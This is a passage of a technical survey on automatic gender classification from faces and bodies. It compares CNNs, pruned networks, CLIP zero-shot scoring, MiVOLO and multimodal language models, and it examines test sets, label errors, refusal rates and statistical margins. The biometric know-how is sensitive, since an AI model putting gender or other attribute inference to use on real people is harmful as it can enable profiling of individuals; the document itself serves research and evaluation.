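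Gajjar also widened the crop, adding half the face's width on each side and half its height above. Accuracy rose from 83.2% to 90.8% on Adience and from 89.2% to 95.3% on LFW. But Gajjar also cut each widened picture into three overlapping crops and combined the network's outputs for the three, so the wider margin may account for only part of the gain.

### More images or better labels

Antipov and colleagues also trained the small 2015 network on random subsets of CASIA-WebFace to test how many training images are necessary. Training on half of the images gave about the same accuracy on LFW as training on all of them. Training on a tenth gave 95.98% accuracy, so increasing the training set from about 45,000 images to about 450,000 removed only a quarter of the errors.

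The number of different people mattered more than the number of images. Keeping half of the people instead of half of the images lowered accuracy by a further 0.3 points. The researchers take this to mean that the collection has more images per person than necessary, and that a more varied collection would have improved the network. The Bristol collection, with its 300,000 names, is varied in this way.

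Even so, G6 did worse than the small 2015 network. With tight crops, it still made about 426 errors on the test faces, compared with about 310 for the 2015 network. The two had the same number of layers and input size, and used the same detector for their training faces, but G6 had more filters and nearly ten times as many training faces.

Random labelling errors alone can't explain the difference. If 10% of the Bristol labels were wrong at random, the four million labels would still be as useful as about 2.7 million clean ones, six times as many as in CASIA-WebFace. Errors tied to appearance could do more damage. The training procedures also differed. Antipov and colleagues randomly mirrored the training faces and applied dropout, which switches off random parts of a network during training to prevent overfitting, to both the convolutional and fully connected layers. Jia and colleagues used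 dropout only in the fully connected layer. To separate the effect of the data from that of the training procedure, someone would have to train the same network in the same way on each collection separately.

The networks with the best results on LFW had very different amounts of gender-labelled data:

| Network | Faces with gender labels | Pretraining | Test faces | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
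| Small 2015 network | about 45,000 | none | 10,147 | 95.98% |
| Small 2015 network | about 450,000 | none | 10,147 | 96.94% |
| G6, loose crop | 4.2 million, weak | none | 10,147 | 96.67% |
| G16, loose crop | 4.2 million, weak | 2.6 million faces | 10,147 | 98.90% |
| CNN with hand-designed features | about 28,000 | none | 13,233 | 98.00% |
| ResNet-50 | about 250,000, cleaned | several million faces | 13,233 | 99.3% |

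Castrillón-Santana and colleagues trained the combined system in the fifth row on GROUPS. On LFW, its CNN alone scored 94.48% and its hand-designed features alone scored 94.10%, but together they scored 98.00%, so the two must have made largely different mistakes. The system used less than 1% as many labelled faces as G16 and was tested on the full LFW collection, which includes the difficult faces missing from the smaller test set.

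The ResNet-50 network of 2017 did better than G16 with about one seventeenth as many gender labels. It still depended on a large collection of faces, but most of them needed identity labels rather than gender labels. Its lead over G16 could come from cleaner gender labels, a better architecture or better pretraining. The pretrained ResNet-50 was also much better than VGG-Face at deciding whether two photographs show the same person, with accuracies on LFW of 99.3% and 97.2% respectively.

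The 98.90% result shows that a deep, pretrained network can learn from millions of unchecked gender labels and still make very few errors on LFW. It doesn't show that millions of labels are necessary, or even that they helped much, because Jia and colleagues never trained G16 on fewer. If G16 did nearly as well with 40,000 or 400,000 labels, most of its accuracy would be due to the pretraining. But a large network might keep improving with more data after a small one has stopped.

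### How few features are enough

A pretrained network contains many features that are useless for gender. Tian, Arbel and Clark (2017), in *Deep LDA-Pruned Nets for Efficient Facial Gender Classification*, removed them from a VGG-16 network that they had pretrained on ImageNet and then trained for gender. Its last convolutional layer has 512 filters. For each photograph they recorded the highest value in each filter's map, which gave 512 features per face, and then rated every feature by

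ICC = s²(b) / (s²(b) + s²(w))

Here s²(b) is the variance between the average man and the average woman, and s²(w) is the variance among people of the same gender. If a feature that responds to goatees has a between-gender variance of 1 and a within-gender variance of 0.5, its ICC is 0.67. A feature that responds to glasses may vary just as much overall, but if men and women wear glasses about equally often, its ICC is close to zero. Tian and colleagues found features of both kinds in their network, and others that responded to hairlines, curly hair, ears and noses.

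They kept the features with the highest ICC, traced which filters in the earlier layers contributed to them, and deleted the rest. After retraining what was left, they replaced the fully connected layers with an SVM or another simple classifier. On LFW, four features were enough to match the full network's 90.3%, and 63 features gave the best result, 92.4%. On CelebA, the full network did slightly better than 105 features, at 98.0% compared with 97.7%.

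The four-feature network took up 7 megabytes instead of more than 500 and ran 11 times faster. Most of the reduction in size must have come from replacing the fully connected layers, which hold about 90% of the weights in a network of this kind.

Four features are fewer than the 16 in the small 2015 network and far fewer than Shan's 500, but these numbers aren't directly comparable. Each of the four is computed by 13 layers, and about a quarter of the weights in the convolutional layers were still needed. Training had already adapted the network to gender, and any gender classifier ends by reducing a face to a single score. The full network's 90.3% on LFW was also a low target, well below Shan's result on easier faces from the same collection.

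After Tian and colleagues pruned VGG-16 to about as many convolutional weights as AlexNet, a much shallower network, it was more accurate than AlexNet. Its accuracy fell sharply only after they had removed about 80% of its convolutional weights.

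## Transformers and models trained on captions

VGG16 and ResNet-50 learned to classify gender from faces labelled "male" or "female". Since 2021, researchers have also had models that learned what men and women look like from images on the web and their captions.

### Captions as weak labels

A caption such as "A man repairs his bicycle" contains two words that indicate gender, although it wasn't written as a label. To match captions to pictures, a model has to learn what people described with these words usually look like. Captions therefore act as weak labels, like the names in the Bristol image searches, but they describe much more than gender.

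Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained CLIP, the model in the Adience experiment, on 400 million pictures with accompanying text (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*), about 75 times as many pictures as in the larger Bristol set. Like the Bristol researchers, they started from search queries. They used about 500,000 queries and kept up to 20,000 picture-text pairs for each. CLIP learned from the full text that came with each picture, whereas the Bristol researchers used the query as the label.

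A caption describes a whole picture rather than one face, so if the picture shows a couple, the word "her" doesn't indicate which of the two it refers to. This problem is limited. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* found both men and women in only 17% of the pictures of people in a public collection about the size of CLIP's. It also found that 42% of the boxes that software drew around people showed men and 35% showed women. Most of the rest were unclear.

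Gendered words in captions are also sometimes wrong. *Mitigating Gender Bias in Captioning Systems* (2020) took gender labels from human-written captions in the COCO image collection, then had three people check a sample. They confirmed 92% of the labels for women and 95% of those for men. In some of the other pictures, the person's gender was unclear and the caption writers had guessed from context. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) tried longer word lists and required more captions to agree, but the labels remained inaccurate or incomplete. Text from the web is probably worse, since most of its authors weren't trying to describe a picture.

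### How CLIP learns to match pictures and text

CLIP's lists of numbers come from two networks, one for pictures and one for text. Training repeats these steps:

1. Take 32,768 pictures with their captions, convert each picture and each caption into a list of numbers, and scale every list to length 1.
2. Multiply each picture's list with each caption's list, number by number, and add up the products. The result is their similarity.
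3. Adjust both networks to raise the similarity of the 32,768 real pairs and lower that of the roughly one billion wrong ones.

Suppose a batch contained only two captions, "a man with his dog" and "a woman with her dog", and the picture shows the woman. If its similarity is 0.28 with the first caption and 0.30 with the second, CLIP gives the correct caption a probability of

p = 1/(1 + e^(−(0.30 − 0.28)/τ))

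The constant τ sets how strongly small differences in similarity affect p. It starts at 0.07 in training, so a difference of 0.02 gives p = 0.57 and a penalty, −ln p, of 0.56. If the difference grew to 0.10, p would rise to 0.81 and the penalty would fall to 0.21. The two captions differ only in gender, so the networks can reduce this penalty only by learning to distinguish men from women.

The version of CLIP that did best on Adience processes images with a transformer. It divides a 224 by 224 pixel image into 256 patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. In every layer, a step called attention calculates how relevant each patch is to every other patch, then updates each one with a weighted average of the others. The first layer can therefore combine information from the jaw and the hair, while a CNN needs several layers to connect distant parts of the face.

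Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues compared three versions of CLIP on whole faces from Adience. The largest transformer reached the 95.54% given earlier, a smaller one with 86 million weights reached 94.06%, and a convolutional version with 167 million weights reached 92.17%. The convolutional version needs larger input images, so the researchers had to enlarge the face crops more, which may explain part of the difference.

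### The zero-shot rule

Zero-shot classification uses a general model without any training examples for the task. In symbols, the score from the Adience experiment is

score = I · (T_male − T_female)

A positive score means "male". I is the list of numbers for the face crop, and T_male and T_female are the lists for the "man" and "woman" phrases. The dot stands for the calculation in step 2 of training.

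The subtraction removes what the two phrases have in common. In a simplified example, each list has only three numbers, which stand for "face photograph", "masculine" and "feminine". (Real features don't have such tidy meanings.) T_male might be (0.8, 0.6, 0) and T_female (0.8, 0, 0.6), so the difference is (0, 0.6, −0.6). A face with the features (0.90, 0.20, 0.39) has a similarity of 0.84 to the male phrase and 0.95 to the female one. Both are high mainly because the picture is a face photograph. Subtracting the female similarity from the male one cancels that part and leaves a score of −0.11, so the program outputs "female".

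The wording of the phrases matters somewhat. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tried ten pairs of phrases, and no pair was best for both genders and all three versions of CLIP. Averaging the text features of all ten pairs gave more consistent results, and the 95.54% comes from this average.

Training on gender labels improves CLIP's accuracy very little. An SVM trained on CLIP's features or scores reached at most 95.87% on whole faces, the same accuracy as moving the threshold. Radford and colleagues found a similarly small gain on FairFace, a face collection designed to balance race, gender and age. Zero-shot CLIP classified 96.9% of men and 97.0% of women correctly, and a linear classifier trained on CLIP's features and FairFace's labels reached 97.2% and 97.8%. FairFace's own model, trained on the same labels without CLIP, scored about 94%.

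*Benchmarking Foundation Models for Zero-Shot Biometric Tasks* (2025) trained simple classifiers on features from several caption-trained models and tested them on AgeDB, a collection of celebrity faces. Five kinds of classifier scored between 99.27% and 99.65% with features from one of these models, BLIP-Large. These features therefore contain nearly all the information needed to classify gender from clear pictures of whole faces.

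### Wrong threshold or missing information

The zero-shot rule is a linear classifier without the constant b, so it cannot correct for scores that are uniformly too high or too low. This hardly matters for whole faces, because the scores of men and women fall on opposite sides of zero. When Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues used eye crops, many women had positive scores and were misclassified as men. Moving the threshold raised accuracy on women from 54.86% to 87.64% but lowered accuracy on men from 98.8% to 82.5%.

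With the threshold at zero, overall accuracy was 20 points lower for eyes than for whole faces. With the best threshold for each, it was 10.6 points lower, so a badly placed threshold caused roughly half of the original gap. The other half remains because the scores of men and women overlap, and no threshold can fully separate them. Training an SVM on labelled eye pictures raised accuracy only from 85.29% to 86.17%, so most of the remaining errors occur because CLIP's features lack the necessary information, at least in a form a linear classifier can use.

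Even when the researchers shrank the whole-face pictures to a quarter of their width and height, CLIP classified more women correctly from them than from full-size eye pictures, so low resolution isn't the main reason the eye pictures gave worse results. A different network might still do better with eye pictures, although the best earlier result on Adience, from a CNN, was only 83.34%.

The reason the threshold was wrong is less clear. Captions that mislabel one gender more often could shift it, as unequal flip rates do. The larger number of men in the training pictures could also shift it, but the imbalance found in LAION-400M seems too small to explain the error. If the scores for eyes followed two bell curves of equal width, a threshold suited to 42 men for every 35 women would lower accuracy on women by only about two points, but the actual threshold lowered it by more than 30. Web pictures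 captioned as a woman's eye may also often show heavy makeup, so that an eye without makeup matches the phrase poorly.

Moving the threshold also requires some labelled pictures, so the corrected method is no longer strictly zero-shot. With the new threshold, the reported spread in accuracy on men between the five parts of the test grew from 0.66 to 7.85 points.

### MiVOLO and the rest of the body

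The MiVOLO model of Kuprashevich and Tolstykh is a transformer that gets more information by using two crops, one of the face and one of the body. It processes them as follows:

1. It cuts each crop into 784 patches and converts every patch into 192 numbers.
2. It uses attention between the crops, so that face patches take in information from body patches and the other way round.
3. It merges the two sets of patches and passes them through further layers.
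4. It outputs two numbers for gender and one for age.

During training, the researchers often left out the face and sometimes the body, so the network learned to work with only a face or only a body. Body crops often include parts of other people, which a program removes before the network uses the crops.

On LAGENDA, whose labels come from crowd votes with at least 75% agreement, MiVOLO scored 96.72% with only the face crop and 97.36% with both face and body crops, which is about a fifth fewer errors. It scored 93.57% with only the body, on the 89% of pictures with a usable body crop. Adding the body made almost no difference on the celebrity pictures in IMDB-Clean, where accuracy rose from 99.52% to 99.55%.

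### The 2024 comparison with general models

Multimodal models such as ChatGPT connect an image network to a language model. The language model receives features of the image's patches along with the user's question, and writes its answer as text. In 2024, Kuprashevich and colleagues compared several of these models with an improved MiVOLO on 3,062 people from LAGENDA. They asked each general model for the person's perceived gender and age in a fixed format. They also repeated the test with the faces removed.

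| Model | Whole body | Face removed |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-NeXT 34B | 99.51% | 97.82% |
| ShareGPT4V 7B | 99.44% | 97.24% |
| LLaVA 1.5 7B | 99.38% | 94.85% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4o | 98.66% | 96.92% |
| ChatGPT with GPT-4V | 98.43% | 93.02% |
| Improved MiVOLO | 97.71% | 95.61% |

All the general models beat MiVOLO when given images of the whole person. LLaVA-NeXT did about as well without the face as MiVOLO did with it. ChatGPT did worse than the free models and sometimes misclassified men with long hair.

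The researchers removed more than 21% of the pictures in their original sample because ChatGPT wouldn't answer. *Who Gets Counted?* (2026), which tests language models on people's names, offers a useful distinction for reporting such results, between conditional accuracy, the share of correct labels among the cases a model answered, and total accuracy, the share among all cases. If ChatGPT with GPT-4V labelled 79% of the pictures and got 98.43% of those right, its total accuracy was about 78%.

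There is little sign that removing these pictures also made the test easier for the other models. On the full LAGENDA test, which includes pictures that ChatGPT refused, LLaVA-NeXT scored 99.47% and MiVOLO 97.99%, almost the same as on the sample.

Kuprashevich and colleagues then fine-tuned ShareGPT4V, which had already learned from pictures and text, on their training set of hundreds of thousands of hand labels. This raised its gender accuracy on the 3,062 people only from 99.44% to 99.51%, or by about two people. There was little room for improvement, since the crowd labels themselves were right only 99.72% of the time on control pictures.

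The drawback of the general models was the computing time they needed. The fine-tuned model took about two and a half hours on eight graphics processors to process LAGENDA's 84,192 people. The original MiVOLO handled 971 pictures per second on one graphics processor, so the whole test would take it about a minute and a half.

### What "face-based" means

ShareGPT4V was more accurate when fine-tuned and tested on body crops than on face crops. On the full LAGENDA test, the body-crop version scored 99.53% (about 400 errors) and the face-crop version scored 97.56% (about 2,050 errors). The body crop includes the face, but also hair, clothes, build and some of the surroundings.

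An accuracy of 99.5% from such a crop therefore measures how well a model reproduces viewers' judgments of a whole person, not how well it recognises gender from faces. This may be what a user wants for sorting a photo collection. But a classifier that relies on clothes can fail when people wear uniforms, and its advantage disappears when only the face is available. On Adience, which consists of face pictures, the version trained on bodies scored 95.65% and the one trained on faces 96.63%.

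It is best to call a system "face-based" only if it receives just a face crop, and to state how tight the crop is. By that standard, CLIP's 95.54% on Adience is a face-based result, and the 98.4–99.5% results in the 2024 comparison are not. Results with the face removed also can't be used to measure how much a model used the face when it was visible, because clothes and face often provide the same information and a model may do well with either one.

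### More recent tests

In *Demographic and Linguistic Bias Evaluation in Omnimodal Language Models*, Elobaid (2026) tested four models that accept images, audio and video. The images came from Casual Conversations V1 and V2, two collections of videos of people talking. The models received full-size images, so these results aren't strictly face-based either.

| Model | V1 | V2 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 96.7% | 97.5% |
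| Gemma 3n | 98.8% | 94.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 95.9% | 95.0% |
| Phi-4 Multimodal | 95.4% | 48.8% |

With only 120 pictures per gender, a difference of two points is about five pictures, so the table isn't enough to tell which of the first three models is best. Phi-4's 48.8% is no better than always giving the same answer. It did well on the similar V1 pictures, so it can probably recognise gender, and its low score here must have another cause.

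Answers can also depend on what else is in the prompt. Xiang, Nakashima and Garcia (2026), in *Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning*, showed six open models a picture of a person at work and compared the probabilities of "his" and "her" as the next word in a sentence about that person. The error rate of one model, MiniCPM-o 2.6, was 27.5 points higher for women than for men. When eight example pictures of women were added to the prompt, it was 27.2 points higher for men. The test pictures contained the same information both times, so the examples must have had much the same effect as moving the decision threshold.

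The gap was under two points for all six models when they wrote captions freely. However, the researchers counted captions without gendered words as correct, which made errors rarer.

### When models refuse

Refusals vary widely between models and tasks. In 2024, Kuprashevich and colleagues couldn't test Gemini Ultra because it rejected every picture of a person, but Elobaid's four models answered every question. *VISTA* (2026) asked six somewhat older models about people in pictures. Phi-3.5-Vision refused in 49–65% of cases, depending on the person's ethnic group, and Qwen2-VL in 35–51%. The other four, including GPT-4o-mini, refused in at most 2.2%. Some refusals were empty answers, and others were statements that one shouldn't judge people by their appearance. Leaving out refusals changes the mix of people in the test if refusal rates differ between groups.

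The same model may also refuse to infer gender from one kind of input but not another. GPT-4o classified gender from pictures in the 2024 comparison, but in *The Model Hears You* (2025) it refused every direct request to name a speaker's gender from a recording, as OpenAI had trained it to do. Refusals are stricter for other personal characteristics. In *Physiognomy Revisited* (2026), GPT and Gemini models consistently refused to guess from a photograph whether someone was gay, although they edited photographs to make people look "gay" or "straight" when asked.

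In *Who Gets Counted?*, every prompt change that reduced refusals also reduced accuracy among the answered cases. That study concerned names, but the same is likely for pictures if models tend to refuse the harder ones.

### Pictures without a gender cue

A classifier with only two outputs assigns every image to one of them. Radford and colleagues point out that CLIP returns some result for any list of classes a developer writes, so with the phrases "man" and "woman" it would assign a gender even to a picture of a chair. The choice of classes can strongly affect the result. In one of their tests, where the list included crime-related and non-human classes, CLIP put 35.0% of images of children aged three to nine into one of those classes. Adding the class "child" reduced this to 4.3%.

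In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) tested what models answer when a picture doesn't show the person's gender. They generated 60 pictures of faceless or hidden figures for each of 15 occupations, and a person removed any with visible signs of gender. When they asked four open models what the figure was doing, three almost always wrote "the person" or something similar. The fourth, a version of LLaVA, sometimes mentioned a gender, usually male.

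The researchers then asked the models to guess "male" or "female" in one word. Averaged over the 15 occupations, the models answered "male" for 76–88% of the pictures. If their answers had matched the share of men in each occupation in the United States, that figure would have been 42%. They labelled 88–97% of the hairdressers male, although 92% of American hairdressers are women. Makeup artists were the only occupation that all four models labelled mostly female.

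Occupational stereotypes alone can't explain these answers. Qwen2.5-VL labelled 42% of the pilots female but only 12% of the hairdressers, so it must have responded to something else in the pictures. The image generator may have drawn many of the faceless figures with a masculine build that the person checking them didn't notice. Real photographs of construction workers and nurses gave similar results, but the researchers had only about ten of each.

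Marin-Llobet and colleagues also compared the models' internal features with those of words such as "mother" and "father". For several occupations, including florist and hairdresser, the features leaned towards the female words in the middle layers, but this lean weakened or disappeared before the output. To test whether the lean affected the answers, they removed the difference between the female and male words from one middle layer of Qwen2-VL. The share of nurses it labelled female fell from 65% to 30%, so the model had been using that difference. As with the eye pictures, when a model answers "male", its features may still contain signs of a woman.

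The obvious remedy is to add a class for unclear cases, as *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* did. It trained a small model on labels that larger multimodal models agreed on, with four classes including "unclear". People who checked the model's output found no men labelled as women or women labelled as men. But the model sometimes used clothing to assign a gender to mostly hidden people whom the checkers labelled "unclear".

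In *Automated Evaluation of Gender Bias Across 13 Large Multimodal Models* (2025), an automated judge decided whether generated pictures showed a man, and a human rater agreed with it on 135 of 140. Most of the disagreements involved hidden faces or other ambiguous cues, where the human was more likely to guess than the automated judge.

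## Test sets and what an accuracy figure means

LLaVA-NeXT scored 99.51% in the 2024 comparison, and the 16-layer network of Jia and colleagues scored 98.90% on LFW. These figures don't show which classifier is better, because the two tests used different photographs, labelled by different people. The table describes seven common test sets. The last column gives high scores from recent years, but not all of them are records.

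| Test set | Size | Photographs | Who assigned the gender label | What tests leave out | High recent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FERET, colour version | 14,126 images of 1,199 people | Portraits taken for research | Supplied with the collection | Often all but frontal views | 99% (2020), without rejected images |
| LFW | 13,233 images of 5,749 people | News articles on the web | Each research group added its own | Faces the detector missed, and often more | 99.3% (2017) |
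| GROUPS | 28,231 faces in 5,080 pictures | Group photographs | Annotators | Sometimes children or small faces | 91.34% (2017) |
| Adience | 26,580 images of 2,284 people | Flickr | Outside viewers | Sometimes all but frontal faces | 97.61% (2024) |
| CelebA | 202,599 images of 10,177 people | Celebrity pictures from online media | A labelling company | Everyone but celebrities | 97.17% (2025) |
| FairFace | 108,501 images | Web photographs | Outside viewers | All but 10,954 validation images | 97.5% (2024) |
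| LAGENDA | 84,192 people in 67,159 images | Open Images, a public collection | Ten crowd workers per person | People on whom under 75% of voters agreed | 99.54% (2024) |

For Adience and FairFace, accuracy means agreement with people who looked at the pictures. *Are Commercial Face Detection Models as Biased as Academic Models?* (2022) describes Adience's labels as apparent gender, and *Gender Stereotyping Impact in Facial Expression Recognition* (2022) does the same for FairFace's. The CelebA score comes from *Fairness is in the details* (2025), which ran FairFace's classifier on CelebA. The classifier's face detector sometimes picked out a face in the background, so some of the errors may be correct answers about the wrong person. A network from 2017 had already reached 98.0% on CelebA.

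The FERET score shows how much rejected images can matter. *MAAD-Face* (2020) compared Microsoft's Azure face service with a new classifier on portraits taken from the front, the side and angles in between. With frontal lighting, Azure was 99% accurate, but it rejected 4% of the frontal images and 85% of the profiles. With side lighting, it rejected 99% of the profiles and classified the rest correctly. The new classifier was only 83% accurate on profiles with frontal lighting, but it rejected just 2% of them, so it labelled about five times as many of these profiles correctly as Azure did.

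### Six tests called LFW

*Labeled Faces in the Wild* (LFW) describes a collection for testing whether software can tell if two photographs show the same person. Huang, Ramesh and colleagues ran the Viola–Jones face detector on news photographs, then removed false detections and anyone they couldn't name. Because of the detector, LFW has few side views and few faces seen from above or below. Researchers who used LFW to test gender classification often removed more faces.

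| Faces | Test by | Which faces |
|---|---|---|
| 6,840 | Ren and Li | No small or heavily covered faces |
| 7,443 | Shan | Nearly frontal faces whose gender was easy to establish |
| 10,147 | Jia and Cristianini | Faces that passed the Viola–Jones detector and a landmark check |
| 13,061 | Jia and colleagues | Faces that a newer detector found |
| 13,088 | Dago-Casas and colleagues | All but 145 |
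| 13,233 | Castrillón-Santana and colleagues | All |

Jia and colleagues write that Shan also left out baby faces. That can't have changed much, since Labeled Faces in the Wild has very few children and no babies, according to its home page. Its creators add that it has relatively few women and very few people over 80, and that it isn't large enough to show that software has been thoroughly tested.

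The 16-layer network scored 98.69% on the 13,061 faces, with about 171 errors. Counting the 172 faces that the detector missed as errors would lower the score to 97.4% on all of LFW. The same calculation lowers the 98.90% on 10,147 faces to 75.8%, because the older filter rejected 3,086 photographs. The lower figures are the share of all LFW photographs that the complete system, including its face detector, labels correctly.

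Other collections have the same problem. Shan lists accuracies of 86.54% on 500 FERET faces, 96.62% on 1,755 and 94.3% on 2,409. Adience tests range from 11,299 frontal faces to the full 26,580 images, and Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues warn that published scores may not be fully comparable.

Accuracy on GROUPS can differ by almost five points depending on which faces are tested. Jia and colleagues' network scored 91.34% on nearly the whole collection and 96.10% on the 24,743 faces of people older than 12, so the roughly 3,400 children account for about 1,470 of the 2,440 errors. The network classified only about 57% of the children correctly, which is not much better than guessing.

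### The mix of men and women

Test sets differ in their share of women, which can change the overall accuracy. Women make up 39.5% of Shan's LFW faces, 50.8% of LAGENDA and 52.6% of the frontal Adience faces. FairFace's training set is 47% female, according to *Understanding Fairness of Gender Classification Algorithms Across Gender-Race Groups* (2020). Shan's best classifier scored 94.81% on the LFW faces. If its accuracy on women and on men stayed the same, it would score 94.2% on a set with Adience's mix. The 0.6-point difference is larger than the gains reported for some new methods.

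### The same person or photograph on both sides

In LFW, 9,164 of the 13,233 images show the 1,680 people who have at least two photographs. If the images were split at random, most test faces would belong to people who might also be in the training set. A network could then recognise a person and repeat the label it had learned for that person. Shan's folds prevent this, and Adience's standard folds keep each Flickr album together.

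Splitting a dataset by name can put the same person on both sides of the split if that person appears under more than one name. The LFW home page lists Talisa Bratt and Talisa Soto as the same person, and Wang Nan also appears as Nan Wang. *Comparing Human and Machine Bias in Face Recognition* (2021) found that LFW and CelebA divided people between several names because of spelling, almost exclusively when the names weren't typically Western.

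Near-duplicates are harder to find than exact copies. Huang and colleagues counted two images as duplicates if they came from the same original photograph, regardless of later editing. They found many pairs that looked alike but differed considerably in their pixel values because one image had been cropped, rescaled or compressed. Jia and colleagues compared images pixel by pixel to separate their web images from LFW, but this method can miss such pairs. They also compared names, which catches some of these pairs but not a copy that appears under another person's name. LFW itself has at least three such copies, including a photograph that appears as both Emmy Rossum and Eva Amurri.

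CelebA has many more duplicates. Wu, Bezold and colleagues (2022), in *Consistency and Accuracy of CelebA Attribute Values*, found 5,068 duplicate pairs and expected to find more with a looser search. They compared only images of the same person. CelebA's recommended split keeps all of a person's images in one part, so none of these pairs is divided between the training and test sets, but a random split of the images could divide them.

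### Choosing a model on the test data

Huang and colleagues warn that choosing the best of several models on the test set overstates its accuracy. Suppose a researcher tests 20 versions of a network on 10,147 faces, and each version has a true accuracy of 98.8%. Chance moves each score up or down by about 0.11 points. If these fluctuations were independent, the best of the 20 would score about 99.0% on average. In practice the gain is smaller, because all versions are tested on the same photographs and tend to misclassify the same difficult ones.

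LFW comes with one division of the data for developing a method and another for the final test, which researchers should ideally run only once. These divisions contain pairs of faces, so gender researchers had to devise their own. For the 98.90% result, Jia and colleagues split the test faces in half, used one half for validation and the other for testing, then swapped them. This keeps the final test separate from the choice of model, but the model is still tuned to photographs like those in LFW.

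Kuprashevich and colleagues appear to have used the LAGENDA test set to compare versions of their model from different stages of training. They preferred the version trained on the first 40% of the data, which estimated age better. Its gender accuracy was 99.45%, compared with 99.53% at the end of training, so the choice didn't inflate the gender score.

### Celebrities that a model may know

A model trained on web pictures and captions may classify an actress as a woman because it recognises her. Its training data may even include the test photograph. Kuprashevich and colleagues therefore preferred LAGENDA to the celebrity pictures in IMDB-Clean for their comparison with general models.

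The general models' results show no sign of a large advantage from recognising celebrities. LLaVA-NeXT scored 99.15% on IMDB-Clean, which consists of celebrity pictures, and 99.47% on LAGENDA. MiVOLO, which had far less chance to learn celebrities' names, scored 99.68% on IMDB-Clean and 97.99% on LAGENDA. If recognising famous people had helped LLaVA-NeXT much, it should have gained more from celebrity pictures than MiVOLO did. However, LAGENDA's photographs were also public, so the general models may have seen some of them in training.

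Private photographs would be a better test, because models are less likely to have memorised them. On the researchers' own 104 pictures, LLaVA-NeXT scored 96.15% and both versions of ChatGPT scored 91.35%. But the researchers had chosen pictures that people find difficult, and each error lowers the score by almost a whole percentage point, so the lower scores aren't evidence that the models had memorised the other test sets.

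### How much can be chance

On the 10,147 LFW faces, an accuracy of 98.90% means about 112 errors, and the earlier record of 97.31% means about 273. If each face were an independent draw, the 95% margin for an accuracy p on n faces would be

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

For p = 0.989 and n = 10,147, this gives a margin of 0.2 percentage points. The margin for the earlier record is 0.3 points. Chance can't plausibly explain a difference of 1.6 points.

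The true margins of error are wider because some people appear in more than one photograph. LFW has 2.3 photographs per person on average. A classifier that gets one photograph of a person wrong is likely to get others of that person wrong too, so ten photographs of one person provide less information than one photograph each of ten people.

The variation between folds shows roughly how much this matters. With about 1,490 faces per fold, the formula predicts that Shan's accuracy should typically vary by 0.57 points, but it varied by 1.10. Some of that variation could come from training a new classifier for each fold, but zero-shot CLIP, which involved no training, varied by 1.52 points on Adience, where the formula predicts 0.43. Five folds allow only a rough estimate, but if Shan's ratio of actual to predicted variation also applied to the 98.90% figure, its margin would be about 0.4 points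 instead of 0.2. Researchers can get a more accurate margin by repeatedly drawing people at random, with all their photographs, and recalculating the accuracy each time.

When two classifiers are tested on the same faces, any difference in their accuracy comes from the faces that only one of them classifies correctly. Jia and colleagues' 10-layer network made eight fewer errors than the linear LBP ensemble. If the two gave different answers for 300 faces, chance alone would typically produce a difference of about 17 errors, so a lead of eight would not show that the network is more accurate.

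### The ceiling set by the labels

A classifier that is always right loses points wherever the test label is wrong. Let q be the share of correct labels and a the classifier's true accuracy, and suppose that its errors are unrelated to the errors in the labels. The measured accuracy is then

aq + (1 − a)(1 − q)

The second term covers faces for which the classifier and the label are both wrong, and therefore match.

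If 99.72% of LAGENDA's gender labels are correct, as Kuprashevich and Tolstykh estimated from their control pictures, a perfect classifier would score 99.72%. At the best reported score, 99.54%, the classifier disagrees with the labels for 387 of 84,192 people. About 235 of these disagreements would be label errors and about 152 would be classifier errors, so the classifier's true accuracy would be 99.82%.

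The 99.72% ceiling is uncertain by about 0.2 points, so a model scoring 99.54% could already be at the ceiling. The researchers drew about 3,000 control pictures from IMDB-Clean, and the 0.28% error rate corresponds to only about eight of them. The control pictures also show celebrities, so the labels for ordinary people may be less accurate. Scores near 99.5% are therefore close to the limit of what LAGENDA can measure. The model at 99.54% leads the next one, at 99.53%, by about eight people.

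A classifier can also score above the ceiling by making the same mistakes as the voters. If both mistake a man with long hair for a woman, the classifier's answer counts as correct. This is the right result if the test is meant to measure perceived gender, but not if it is meant to measure the gender in the person's IMDb profile.

LAGENDA's high accuracy ceiling depends partly on its rule that at least eight of ten votes must agree. A face that 95% of viewers would call female passes 99% of the time. If only 70% would, the face passes 38% of the time, so most such faces are excluded. Excluding them can affect the score more than label errors do. For example, suppose the rule removed 3% of people, and a classifier that scored 99.54% on the rest would have matched the majority vote for half of those removed. Its score with everyone included would be 98.1%.

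*Turning a Blind Eye* has a more extreme form of this problem. The researchers removed every IMDb image for which Azure's predicted gender differed from the label. They seem to have taken their test images from the rest, in which case Azure would score 100% on the test.

### Audits of the labels

CelebA's creators say only that a professional labelling company assigned its labels. *Gendered Double Standards in CelebA* points out that the documentation gives little information on how the company settled unclear cases or how consistent its labelling was.

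Wu and colleagues checked CelebA's labels in three ways. First, two people independently labelled 1,000 images and disagreed about "Male" on 23. Second, two people settled their disagreements and compared the result with CelebA's labels, finding errors in 4.2% of 500 "male" labels and 0.18% of 563 "not male" labels. Finally, Wu and colleagues compared the labels on 5,068 pairs of duplicate images and found that 12 pairs had contradictory values for "Male".

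At the audited error rates, about 1.9% of all CelebA gender labels would be wrong, and a perfect classifier would score about 98%. But if these errors were random, about 190 of the duplicate pairs should have contradictory labels, many more than the 12 that Wu and colleagues found. Unclear faces may tend to get the same wrong label each time. Or the audit may overstate the errors because its annotators saw only cropped faces, whereas the company may have seen hair and clothes too. Wu and colleagues suggest this second explanation for errors in the necklace and necktie labels. In either case, the audit gives only a rough upper limit on accuracy, and a network trained on CelebA can exceed it by learning the company's labelling habits.

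*Attributes in Multiple Facial Images* (2018) also found inconsistent labels across photographs of the same person in CelebA's test set. In some cases, the identity label may be wrong rather than the gender label. A cleaned version of CelebA that Wu and colleagues cite omits 5,122 images that were filed under the wrong person.

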